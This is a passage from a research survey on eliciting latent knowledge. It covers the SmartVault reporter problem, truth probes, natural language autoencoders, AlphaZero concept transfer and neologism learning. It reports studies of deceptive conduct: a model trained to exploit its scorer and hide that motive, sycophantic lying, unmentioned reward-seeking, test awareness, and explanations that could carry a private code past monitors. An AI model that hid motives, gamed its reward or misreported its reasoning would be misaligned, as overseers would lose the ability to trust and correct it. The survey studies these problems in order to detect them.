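The argument also assumes that the predictor computes something useful, so that a simple function of its internal values would meet both requirements. In the SmartVault, the easy set might contain only plans that use one of the building's actuators. The first reporter might then safely approve some plans that use two. Since its approvals are never wrong, one can add those plans to the easy set, train a new predictor and reporter, and repeat. If a useful predictor is always available for the next round, the easy set can stop growing only when it covers every case.

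An ability to go slightly beyond the labels would thus become an ability to answer the question everywhere. The proponents find this hard to believe, because applying a concept to very unfamiliar cases seems to depend on what people care about. If surgery turned a dog into its exact mirror image, down to its molecules, the dog would look healthy but would starve, since its body couldn't use any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond, by contrast, would be as good as the original. Someone who knew nothing about mirror-image molecules could not have included this difference in the labels, so it is unclear where a reporter would get it. The proponents conclude that a method with both guarantees is probably impossible, but they did not find a proof.

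Critics have objected to several steps of the argument, which depends mostly on the assumption that a useful predictor is always available. This assumption covers every larger easy set, so anyone who doubts that a reporter could handle the strangest cases has a reason to reject it before the first round. Proponents reply that it would be surprising to reach a point beyond which no predictor could help with even one more case.

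Another objection is that the argument starts with questions that have clear answers, then moves to cases that don't. The mirror-image dog is troubling largely because "healthy" no longer has a clear meaning. A reporter could be allowed to call such cases ambiguous, and the owner could choose among plans that keep the diamond safe by any standard. The proponents respond that recognising when a concept has stopped applying requires knowledge of human values. That seems right for the dog, but the problem is much smaller for a stolen diamond.

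Safety also requires an extremely low error rate. If each new approval had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of 10,000 approvals without a mistake would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. A reporter could be very reliable over a few steps but not over many. The proponents suggest combining reporters trained on different sensors to reduce the error, but these reporters could make the same mistakes.

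The most basic objection is that repetition cannot create information. If the last reporter is right about a case, the original labels, the assumptions built into the method and any new sensor data must together have been enough to settle it. Proponents largely accept this and say the open question is how much information the labels and assumptions contain.

A simpler argument reaches much of their conclusion without any repetition. Suppose two possible worlds agree on every label and on everything inside the predictor, but the right answer to some further case is "yes" in one and "no" in the other. A reporter that must never wrongly say "yes" has to say "no" in both. This reasoning doesn't make it impossible to learn to recognise cats, as the proponents worried it would, because nobody requires a cat classifier never to be wrong. A reporter that is held to that standard can approve only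 what the labels and the method's assumptions already imply. Such a reporter would keep the SmartVault safe, but unless those assumptions were strong, it would reject most of the complicated plans that the owner needed an AI system for.

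## Translating a language model's activations into words

A reporter that must never be wrong can approve almost nothing, so in practice people would use reporters that are sometimes wrong and try to find out how often. Researchers have built several such reporters for language models. Here the language model is the predictor, and the text it reads replaces the camera's video. The first reporters could only classify statements as true or false, while the newest describe an activation in several short paragraphs of English.

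### Truth probes

In 2022 Burns and colleagues proposed *contrast-consistent search*, a way to train a truth probe without any labels. It turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one for each answer, and records the model's activations for them, x⁺ and x⁻. Exactly one of the statements is true, so a truth probe should give them probabilities that add up to 1. Training looks for the probe that minimises

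(p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second discourages the probe from answering 0.5 every time. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Since the probe is trained without human labels, it cannot learn people's mistakes from them.

The probe can also learn something other than truth. Farquhar and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that any feature that holds for exactly one statement in each pair fits the formula as well as truth does. When they added a character's opinion to the text, the probe often learned to predict that opinion. A reporter that gives somebody's opinion when the owner wants the truth is uncomfortably close to a human simulator.

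Mallen and colleagues tested whether labelled probes do better by fine-tuning "quirky" language models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly for "Alice". Probes trained on Alice's prompts usually still gave the right answer on Bob's, even though the model output the wrong one. They did less well on questions harder than those in their training set. The result is encouraging, but the researchers introduced these mistakes deliberately, and mistakes that arise in ordinary training may be harder to separate from the truth.

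Truth probes have since worked in many settings but failed in some important ones. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested linear probes on definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths, and they generalised well across most of these domains. They failed on sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they would like to hear. The additional training that turns a model into a chat assistant moved sycophantic lying even further from other kinds of truth and falsehood. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes also generalise much less well when a task takes a few steps of computation.

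Both weaknesses matter for the SmartVault, whose owner needs answers in hard cases where a person's belief differs from the truth. A geometric measure of how closely two probes align predicts almost perfectly how well one will work in the other's domain (R² = 0.98). But the measure requires two trained probes, and nobody could train the second one without labelled examples of hidden thefts.

### From an activation to text and back

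A truth probe also needs someone to think of the right statement to test. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that needs neither a question nor a labelled answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, they trained one model to describe an activation in words and a second model to recover the activation from the description. If the second model succeeds, the description must contain a good deal of information about the activation.

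A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) starts from an activation h, which the researchers take from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the language model and scale to a length of 1. The *activation verbalizer* is a copy of the same language model. Its prompt contains a placeholder and an instruction to describe a vector, and the researchers replace the placeholder's own list of numbers with h. The verbalizer then writes an explanation z in four or five short passages. The *activation reconstructor* is another copy, cut off at the layer that h came from. It takes only z as input and outputs an estimate of h.

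If V is the verbalizer and R the reconstructor, training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

L = E[ ‖h − R(z)‖² ], where z is an explanation that V writes for h.

The researchers report the result as the *fraction of variance explained*,

FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ],

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which is at a squared distance of 0.5 from each. If the reconstructor outputs (0.8, 0.4) for the first and (0.4, 0.8) for the second, the squared error is 0.2 each time, and the FVE is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6.

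The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict an activation from its explanation. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write explanations like those that led to better reconstructions. The resulting reconstructions reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

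A description that leaves out too much leads to a poor reconstruction of the activations and a lower reward. Reporters trained on people's answers lack this signal.

### Why reconstruction does not fix the meaning

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge the method's main gap, which is that the formula doesn't require an explanation to be readable or to relate in meaning to what the activation represents. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text degenerated into gibberish while the FVE kept rising.

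To prevent this, the researchers gave both models a *warm start*. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" where each passage stopped. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This training alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from this style of writing. The readable English therefore comes from Claude's guesses and the penalty, not from the reconstruction score.

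Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proved that the score cannot supply meaning. Let σ be any rule that exchanges texts for one another and can be undone. Apply σ to everything the verbalizer writes, and have the reconstructor undo it before reading. Then

(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V,

and every reconstruction score stays exactly the same. For instance, σ could exchange "the diamond is in the room" and "the diamond is gone" wherever they occur. The reconstructor would do just as well as before, but the owner of the vault would believe the opposite of the truth. It is the same difficulty as with a reporter that chooses what words mean, and a high FVE does nothing to exclude it.

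Trained NLAs do not seem to use private codes much. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, translated them into French or shuffled their paragraphs, the FVE dropped only slightly. Denamganaï ran one NLA's reconstructor on explanations from another's verbalizer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the outside reconstructor did no worse than the one trained with the verbalizer, but for Gemma-3-12B it did worse in some tests.

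An explanation in plain English can still be wrong. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successfully reconstructing an activation from its explanation shows only that the explanation identifies the activation, as a fingerprint identifies a person without describing them. They want researchers to check explanations independently, for example by changing a model's internal state and seeing whether its output changes as predicted.

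### Editing an explanation to change the output

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did run some checks of this kind. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model usually completes with a line ending in "rabbit". The verbalizer's explanation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited this explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and fed both versions to the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two reconstructions, Δ, to the model's activation at that point:

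h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength. With a strong enough push, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the commonest endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were clumsy.

Perhaps adding anything to do with mice simply makes the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The user asks for a random odd number, but the system prompt contains a formula that rewards even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gives an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and added the resulting difference to the activation at a single position. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. They take this as evidence that the explanation captures a belief the model holds before it chooses a number. However, the model's behaviour here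 depends on small details of the prompt, and the result did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading. The difference between the two reconstructions contains the edited content, so the model may be responding as if its prompt had included a penalty for even numbers. That would show that the state affects the choice, but the state could be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. This seems right. Subtracting one reconstruction from the other also largely cancels whatever the two explanations share, including false statements. The explanation of the couplet quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt, and the edit still worked. A successful edit is therefore evidence for the edited part of an explanation, but provides little support for the rest.

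Explanations have also led researchers to facts they could confirm by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. In one such conversation, the explanations mentioned Russian well before the user brought up vodka, the only obvious cue, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The researchers therefore looked for and found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

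In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 when the correct sum was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and was relying on it. Tracing the model's features, as Lindsey and colleagues had done for addition, led to the same interpretation.

The method also helped in a test with a known answer. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the model that scores its answers, and to hide this motive. The training led it to do odd things such as adding chocolate to recipes, and an AI auditor had to find out why. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other tools. Researchers had implanted the motive,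 and auditors with an NLA still usually failed, but the result is good evidence that some explanations contain information that is hard to get by questioning the model.

Claims that have no known answer are harder to test. For example, explanations of Opus 4.6's activations suggested that it recognised it was being tested on 26% of the problems in a standard coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. The rate generally changed as expected when researchers made the tests more realistic, or pushed the model's activations towards or away from the idea of a test. Šekrst and Geld reply that the rate would change in the same way if the activations represented only how artificial a prompt looks.

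### False details

Explanations often contain false statements about the text the model has just read. These are easy to catch by comparing the explanation with the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were more often right than those about particular names or quotations. Statements that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring words were also more reliable. Deleting a true statement harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single statement was true. They advise reading explanations for themes and using another method to confirm anything important.

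For the Claude models, the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that the rate rose in smaller open models, even as the explanations became more useful for predicting behaviour. Chen attributes part of the problem to the reward, which compares each activation with a single guess. Suppose activations are single numbers. One explanation fits −1 and +1 equally well. Another fits 0 three-quarters of the time, and −2 and +2 an eighth of the time each. For both, the best single guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1, so the reward cannot distinguish the two explanations, though they mean different things. Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations that fit an explanation. It kept the gains in usefulness while slowing the growth of unsupported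 details.

One can also penalise false statements directly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had a language model compare the explanations with the text and reward the accurate ones. Doing this during a short final phase of training improved accuracy substantially, but doing it throughout training made the explanations vague and hedged, which is an easy way to avoid mistakes. The judge ignored statements about the inner state of the model being explained because it could not check them. As with the viewers' labels in the SmartVault, the training signal covers only what someone can verify. It is an open question whether making a verbalizer more accurate about the text also makes it more accurate about the model's reasoning.

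### An autoencoder that starts from falsehoods

If the reconstruction score does little to keep explanations true, an NLA that starts with false descriptions should be able to score well while still producing them. Zhang and Turner, whose result Denamganaï cites as an example of the gap between the two, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For the warm start, they told Claude to work out what the model would need to predict the next words and then write something related but false. They trained a second NLA normally for comparison, and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether each statement in the explanations was true of the text. They call the statements judged true "plausible", because nobody knows whether they also describe the model's computation.

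| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE after full training | Plausible statements after warm start | Plausible statements after full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberate falsehoods | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

After reinforcement learning, the NLA that started with falsehoods reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal NLA, but 99.3% of its statements were still implausible. The normal NLA lost about two-thirds of its plausible statements during the same training.

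Zhang and Turner suggest two explanations. First, a few true fragments may contain most of the information. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to write falsehoods. An NLA whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each normal description, the one about that last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the falsehoods may themselves be informative. If Claude tends to make up one kind of falsehood about recipes and another about court cases, a reconstructor can learn to infer the topic from the falsehood.

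Training did remove content that didn't help reconstruction. In another run, every description in the warm start ended with the statement that Carthage must be destroyed. This sentence vanished within the first 12% of reinforcement learning, presumably because explanations have a length limit and a sentence that never changes carries no information about the activation. So a verbalizer doesn't simply repeat whatever its warm start contained, but false statements that vary with the text, which are more dangerous, can survive.

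This small experiment used one model of seven billion parameters and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number Anthropic used for the same model. Opus 4.6's explanations did much better, with 64% of their statements about themes judged plausible, 28% of those about names and other entities, and 24% of those about details. The two sets of figures come from different judges and texts, so the comparison is rough. Still, Opus 4.6's NLA had an FVE of only about 0.61, lower than that of either small NLA, which is further evidence that better reconstruction doesn't guarantee truer explanations.

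### Whether a verbalizer needs the activation

A verbalizer could also give correct answers that have little to do with the model under study. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, studied two methods older than NLAs. Patchscopes inserts an activation into the prompt of a language model without any extra training, while LIT fine-tunes a language model to answer questions about activations. Earlier work had tested such methods on factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. Li and colleagues added a simple comparison, in which the same language model received the original text and the question but no activations. The average accuracy over six kinds of question was:

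| Model | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

Neither method beat the text on average. The tests therefore could not show that the verbalizers read anything in the activations except the text, though this doesn't prove that they ignored the activations. To find out whether the text could be read from the activations, Li and colleagues trained a model to recover it from Llama's activations, then gave the recovered text to another copy of Llama that had never seen an activation. That copy did about as well as LIT overall.

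The researchers also invented people with made-up countries, foods and games, and trained the predictor on their biographies. The verbalizer was not trained on these biographies, so it could answer questions about the people only by reading the predictor's activations. Both methods, LIT and Patchscopes, scored zero on every kind of question. The researchers then reversed the roles, so that only the verbalizer had learned the facts. An accurate verbalizer should now have had nothing to report, but LIT answered 12% to 45% of the questions correctly, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes 24% to 50%. Some of these answers would be right by chance, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but the verbalizers were clearly reporting facts that the predictor did not have.

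The zero scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the facts may have been difficult to extract by any method. In a related test, a linear probe trained on the activations scored only 0.18 to 0.38. The experiments also used models of about eight billion parameters and did not include NLAs. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on their own tests too.

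### What explanations add to the text

Bazzani and Mossing looked for cases in which an NLA's descriptions lead to better answers than the text itself. They asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age group, the period a passage of prose came from, and the native language of a person who had written an essay in English. The model received either the document or only an NLA's descriptions of the model's activations at a few points in the document. It was more accurate with the descriptions for nearly all of 32 phrasings of the question. The activations therefore contained information that the model did not use when it answered from the document.

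A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better from the documents alone than Qwen3-8B did from the descriptions, so the documents already contained the clues. This makes the result less useful to anyone who can use a stronger reader. The vault's owner can't, because the predictor understands the scene better than any person does. The relevant comparison for the owner is how well the same weak reader does with and without the NLA's descriptions, and it did better with them.

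More training didn't always improve the explanations. After the first fifth of training, the NLAs got worse at revealing the period of a passage, although their reconstructions kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that explanations have limited space, so details useful for rebuilding the activation crowd out those an auditor would want.

NLAs have helped less with questions about why a model did something. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of unexpected responses and tested which changes to the prompt would alter them. For example, Gemma-3-27B wrongly described the output of a short program in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". A second AI then predicted the effects of such changes. Its predictions were no better with NLAs than with the conversation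 alone, and sparse autoencoders and a verbalizer that answers questions did not improve them either. The NLA's explanations usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but when the feature did cause the behaviour, only 0.6% of the explanations stated this.

The reason could be that a single activation contains little about what the model would have done with a different prompt, but Denamganaï's results suggest that this is not the full explanation. A hint in the prompt sometimes caused a model to choose a particular answer to a multiple-choice question, and Denamganaï identified these cases by rerunning the model without the hint. A linear probe could detect the hint's effect from the activation, but the NLA's explanations never mentioned the hint, and a reader could recover little of its effect from them.

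Denamganaï also measured how well explanations separate true accounts from similar false ones. A language model, the reader, received an explanation and had to pick the true account of a conversation from rivals with one or two facts changed. The score was the reader's improvement over its result with an explanation of a different conversation, as a share of the greatest possible improvement. For example, a reader that scores 0.56 with the wrong explanation and 0.615 with the right one gains 0.055 out of a possible 0.44, or about 12%. The gain was about 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, while a reader given the conversation itself gained 92% to 100%. Yet explanations were fairly good at showing which of several conversations an activation came from. One would expect this difference, because training rewards an explanation for matching its activation but never for ruling out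 a false account of it.

### How a verbalizer resembles a human simulator

A verbalizer can work much as a human simulator does. It can recover the text from the activation, then use its own knowledge to describe what a reader would make of that text. The experiments with recovered text show that this method can match an existing verbalizer's scores. The warm start also encourages this method, because Claude wrote its guesses after seeing only the text.

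But the imitated reader is another language model, which may have knowledge that no person has. The later stage of training also differs, since an NLA's reward depends on the predictor's activation and uses no human answers. If the activation holds something that a reader of the text would miss, mentioning it can improve the reconstruction. The references to Russian before any mention of vodka may be an example.

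NLAs also differ from a human simulator in that they often get visible details wrong. These errors at least give users a reason not to trust any single statement. Training a verbalizer to be accurate about the text would remove many of the errors, so users would lose that warning, but statements about the model's reasoning would be as hard to check as before.

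## Extending human concepts to cover what a model represents

Activation verbalizers describe a model's internal state in words that people already have. If those words describe the model's variables poorly, people could learn new concepts instead. A SmartVault owner who understood the predictor's variables could correctly label scenes that fool an ordinary viewer.

### Science with AI assistants

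Christiano and colleagues considered extending human concepts in their 2021 report. In their report, the people who label scenes reason with their own Bayes net, which they can extend by studying, experimenting and forming hypotheses. AI assistants could do much of this work and explain the results. The assistants might also be untrustworthy, so some researchers propose training them only on tasks that split into pieces small enough for a person to check. Christiano and colleagues assume that this works and that the assistants explain their findings honestly.

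With this help, a person could stage and correctly label even transistor attacks that no unaided operator could devise. Training would then reject a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer.

The difficulty is the amount of computation this could take. The predictor gained its knowledge through gradient descent, which makes any change that improves its predictions, while the assistants have to find changes that people can follow. Getting the same knowledge could take much less computation by one route than by the other. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing a future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, with a system that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The second could easily take more computation to train.

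Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs few resources beyond those used to train the predictor. Within that limit, the assistants might teach people only some of what the predictor represents. A reporter that simulated the best-informed person would then match every label but fail to report a theft that depended on what people hadn't been taught. Christiano and colleagues don't estimate the resources needed for either the training or the teaching.

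### Letting a search choose what people learn

*Imitative generalization* is a proposal to close this gap by using optimisation to find the new concepts. One can picture a change to a person's Bayes net as a set of notes, *z*. The procedure considers many possible sets of notes, trains a model to imitate what a person who had absorbed each set would predict, and searches for the notes that lead to the best predictions:

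z* = the z that maximises Σ log P(videoᵢ | z), summing over the training videos,

where P is the probability that the imitated person gives to what the camera actually showed.

Suppose that playing an old recording to the camera always makes the picture flicker two seconds later. A viewer without notes gives the flicker a probability of 0.01, and a viewer whose notes describe the effect gives it 0.9. The second viewer's log score is −0.1 per flicker instead of −4.6, so the search would keep that note. With the note, a viewer can also recognise a replay from the flicker and suspect a theft.

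This example works because the note adds to what the viewer already believes about recordings and thieves. Christiano and colleagues object that the best notes may replace those beliefs altogether. The search scores notes only on how well they predict video, so nothing requires them to keep a node for "diamond". A person who adopted such notes might predict the video very well and still be unable to say where the diamond is.

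Christiano and colleagues compare learning the predictor's model to receiving from aliens the code of a simulation we live in. Finding its rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but with the code we might need only a few years to work out which parts correspond to everyday objects. The right correspondence might "click into place". They find this plausible, but they want an account of how people would recognise the correspondence for any Bayes net and do not have one. Without it, someone who has learned the predictor's model still lacks a translation map.

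### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess is a good test of whether people can learn a machine's concepts, because AlphaZero plays it better than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found human concepts in AlphaZero's network. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) then looked for concepts that people lack.

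The researchers began with positions in which a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero chose different moves, since these probably require knowledge that the program learned late in training. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. For each position, they compared its preferred continuation with inferior ones from the same search. They looked for a list of weights *v*, mostly zeros, such that v · z, where *z* is the network's activation, was higher at every step along the preferred continuation. Each *v* represented a candidate concept that the preferred plan had more of. To find concepts that a plan avoids, they reversed the comparison.

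The researchers removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts because they failed a test of teachability. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of a concept's example positions. The researchers trained it on some examples, tested it on others, and compared the result with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

To test for novelty, they recorded activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if directions computed from AlphaZero's games reconstructed *v* more accurately than directions computed from human games, regardless of the number of directions used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates survived both filters. "Novel" here means more typical of AlphaZero's games than of grandmasters'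 games, so a grandmaster could already know a "novel" concept but rarely get to use it.

The human students were Vladimir Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave and Dommaraju Gukesh, all of whom have won world titles. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, thanks them by name. Each player first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

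| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because eight rises and two falls with this average imply a value of at least 0.3. The gain could still be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published standard error implies. If each of the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would have risen about 5.5% of the time.

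A bigger problem is that no comparison group of grandmasters studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, although the researchers did compare the AI student's progress with training on random positions. The players may have learned only to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think such experienced players are less susceptible to it, and they call the study a proof of concept. People can learn from a superhuman program without anyone extracting its concepts. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites research by Shin and colleagues in which human Go players improved after programs introduced unconventional moves. The grandmasters' scores are therefore better evidence that they learned from AlphaZero than that they learned these particular concepts.

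The concepts are also hard to describe. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opposing king, then retreated it to the same square. In one continuation, the weakness makes it worth giving up the queen for two lesser pieces. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying and two of four afterwards. The researchers describe the concept as using tactical threats to gain long-term advantages, but concede that it isn't clear exactly what its examples have in common.

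A person can thus learn to apply a concept that nobody can define. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes this kind of test for machine concepts in general. A person predicts whether a concept applies to new examples, and researchers compare the answers with the machine's. A high score would show that the person had learned the concept. For the SmartVault, researchers would also need to know what the concept implies about the diamond.

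### Coining words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing words for communicating with AI systems. Their premise is that people and models have different concepts even where these seem to match. If researchers find a unit that tracks sentiment and call it "sentiment", they may assume that it means what people mean by the word, and a new name would remind them to check whether it does.

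Hewitt and colleagues argue that a long description in ordinary words is no substitute for a new word, because people could hardly talk about houses if they had to define them every time, let alone form words such as "houseboat". They also expect the gap between models' concepts and ours to widen, rather than close, once models surpass people. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that a chess-playing network became less human-like as it became more capable.

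To teach a language model a word *w*, Hewitt and colleagues add a list of numbers, E_w, to its embedding layer and write prompts *x* that contain the word. Each prompt comes with a preferred response y_c and a rejected one y_r. Training then solves

minimise over E_w: the average of L(x, y_c, y_r),

where the loss L falls as the model comes to favour the preferred response. Nothing else in the model changes, so it behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

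A new "length" word replaced "ensure" in instructions that set the length of a response, for example between 600 and 1,000 words. Google's open model Gemma never met the required length on the test prompts when the instructions used "ensure", but met it much more often with the new word.

For the "diversity" word, a stronger model wrote several different responses to each question. Training then taught Gemma to answer a request containing the word with the next response in the series rather than the previous one. In the test, Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would find the number within ten guesses with probability 1 − (8/9)¹⁰, or 69%. Without the word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses gave it only about a 20% chance. The word made its guesses much more varied and greatly improved its chances.

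Both words teach a human concept to a model. To capture one of the model's own concepts, Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score its own responses, then trained a word for what Gemma counts as "good" on the responses it scored highest and lowest. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "not good" in this sense, Gemma refused on safety grounds. The refusal reflects Gemma's preferences, since it often gave refusals its lowest scores. But average scores differed only slightly, at 3.8 out of 5 for "extremely good" responses and 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones.

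The researchers chose the meaning of "good" by selecting the responses, so they did not discover an unknown variable inside Gemma. They also acknowledge that new words don't solve the problem of faithfulness, which is whether an explanation reflects the model's actual concepts. They judge a word by whether people can use it to communicate something useful.

### When a model explains its new words

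In October 2025, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues reported a larger set of experiments in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They trained words for seven simple concepts and then asked Gemma what the words meant. To check an answer, they replaced the word in the prompt with that answer and measured whether Gemma behaved the same way. They scored each result by the share of the gap it closed between Gemma's usual behaviour and the training examples. For one word, Gemma's usual responses averaged 42.9 sentences and the training examples averaged 1.2, so a score of 98% means an average of about two sentences.

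| Concept | New word | Longer description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The longer descriptions worked well on average, but a stronger model produced them by condensing Gemma's answers to a dozen questions. That model may sometimes have drawn on how Gemma answered as well as on the content of the answers.

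Some of Gemma's synonyms would mislead a person. For a word that meant single-sentence answers, it gave "lack". When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average response shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median response from 37 sentences to 4. They call "lack" a *machine-only synonym*. An explanation can therefore have the right effect on a model and still mislead people, which is also a risk with activation verbalizers.

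The most machine-like concept in these experiments was a response to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference response. Gemma produced such responses 67% of the time when prompted with a new word for the concept, and 28% of the time when given five examples instead. For short answers, examples worked better than a new word, at 92% against 74%.

Ordinary instructions can also be enough. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, taught Mistral 7B one word for short answers and another for answers suited to children. For short answers, the new word closed 95.5% of the gap and a plain instruction closed 94.8%. For answers suited to children, the word closed 69.2% and the instruction 85.7%. When they used both words, the score for suitability to children fell to 23.4%. Other researchers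 have adapted the method for different purposes. For example, Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, tie unwanted behaviour to a word that users cannot type.

These words work best for controlling a model. The vault's owner could try to train a word to mean "the diamond is really there", but if the training examples come from scenes that people can judge, the word might just as easily come to mean "a viewer would think the diamond is there".

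### Detecting a missing concept

People have to notice that a concept is missing before they can learn it. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for missing concepts based on how familiar concepts relate to each other.

A traveller who believes the Earth is flat might keep track of the distances to the North and South Poles. On the equator, each is about 10,000 km. Going 100 km north changes them to 9,900 km and 10,100 km, so the traveller expects one distance to grow whenever the other shrinks. But the traveller has no concept of depth. Descending 100 km into the Earth shortens both distances by about 157 km, if each is measured along a sphere at the traveller's depth.

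Let Z be the similarity between two known concepts, and S₁ and S₂ their similarities to a third. The three show *concept frustration* if

sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁ × S₂).

As one polar distance rises, the other falls, so Z is negative. Both fall as depth increases, so S₁ and S₂ are negative and their product is positive. On a flat Earth, depth would affect neither distance and there would be no frustration. Parisini and colleagues call frustration a contradiction, which is too strong, because three quantities can all be negatively correlated with one another. Someone who knew only two of them would not expect this pattern.

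To apply the rule to a network, they represent the known concepts and the candidates for the third as directions in its activations. The known directions come from a *concept bottleneck model*, which predicts human concepts from an activation and uses only those to perform a task. The candidates are SAE features. The similarity between a known direction *q* and a candidate *d* is based on

qᵀFd, where F is the average of p(1 − p)ggᵀ.

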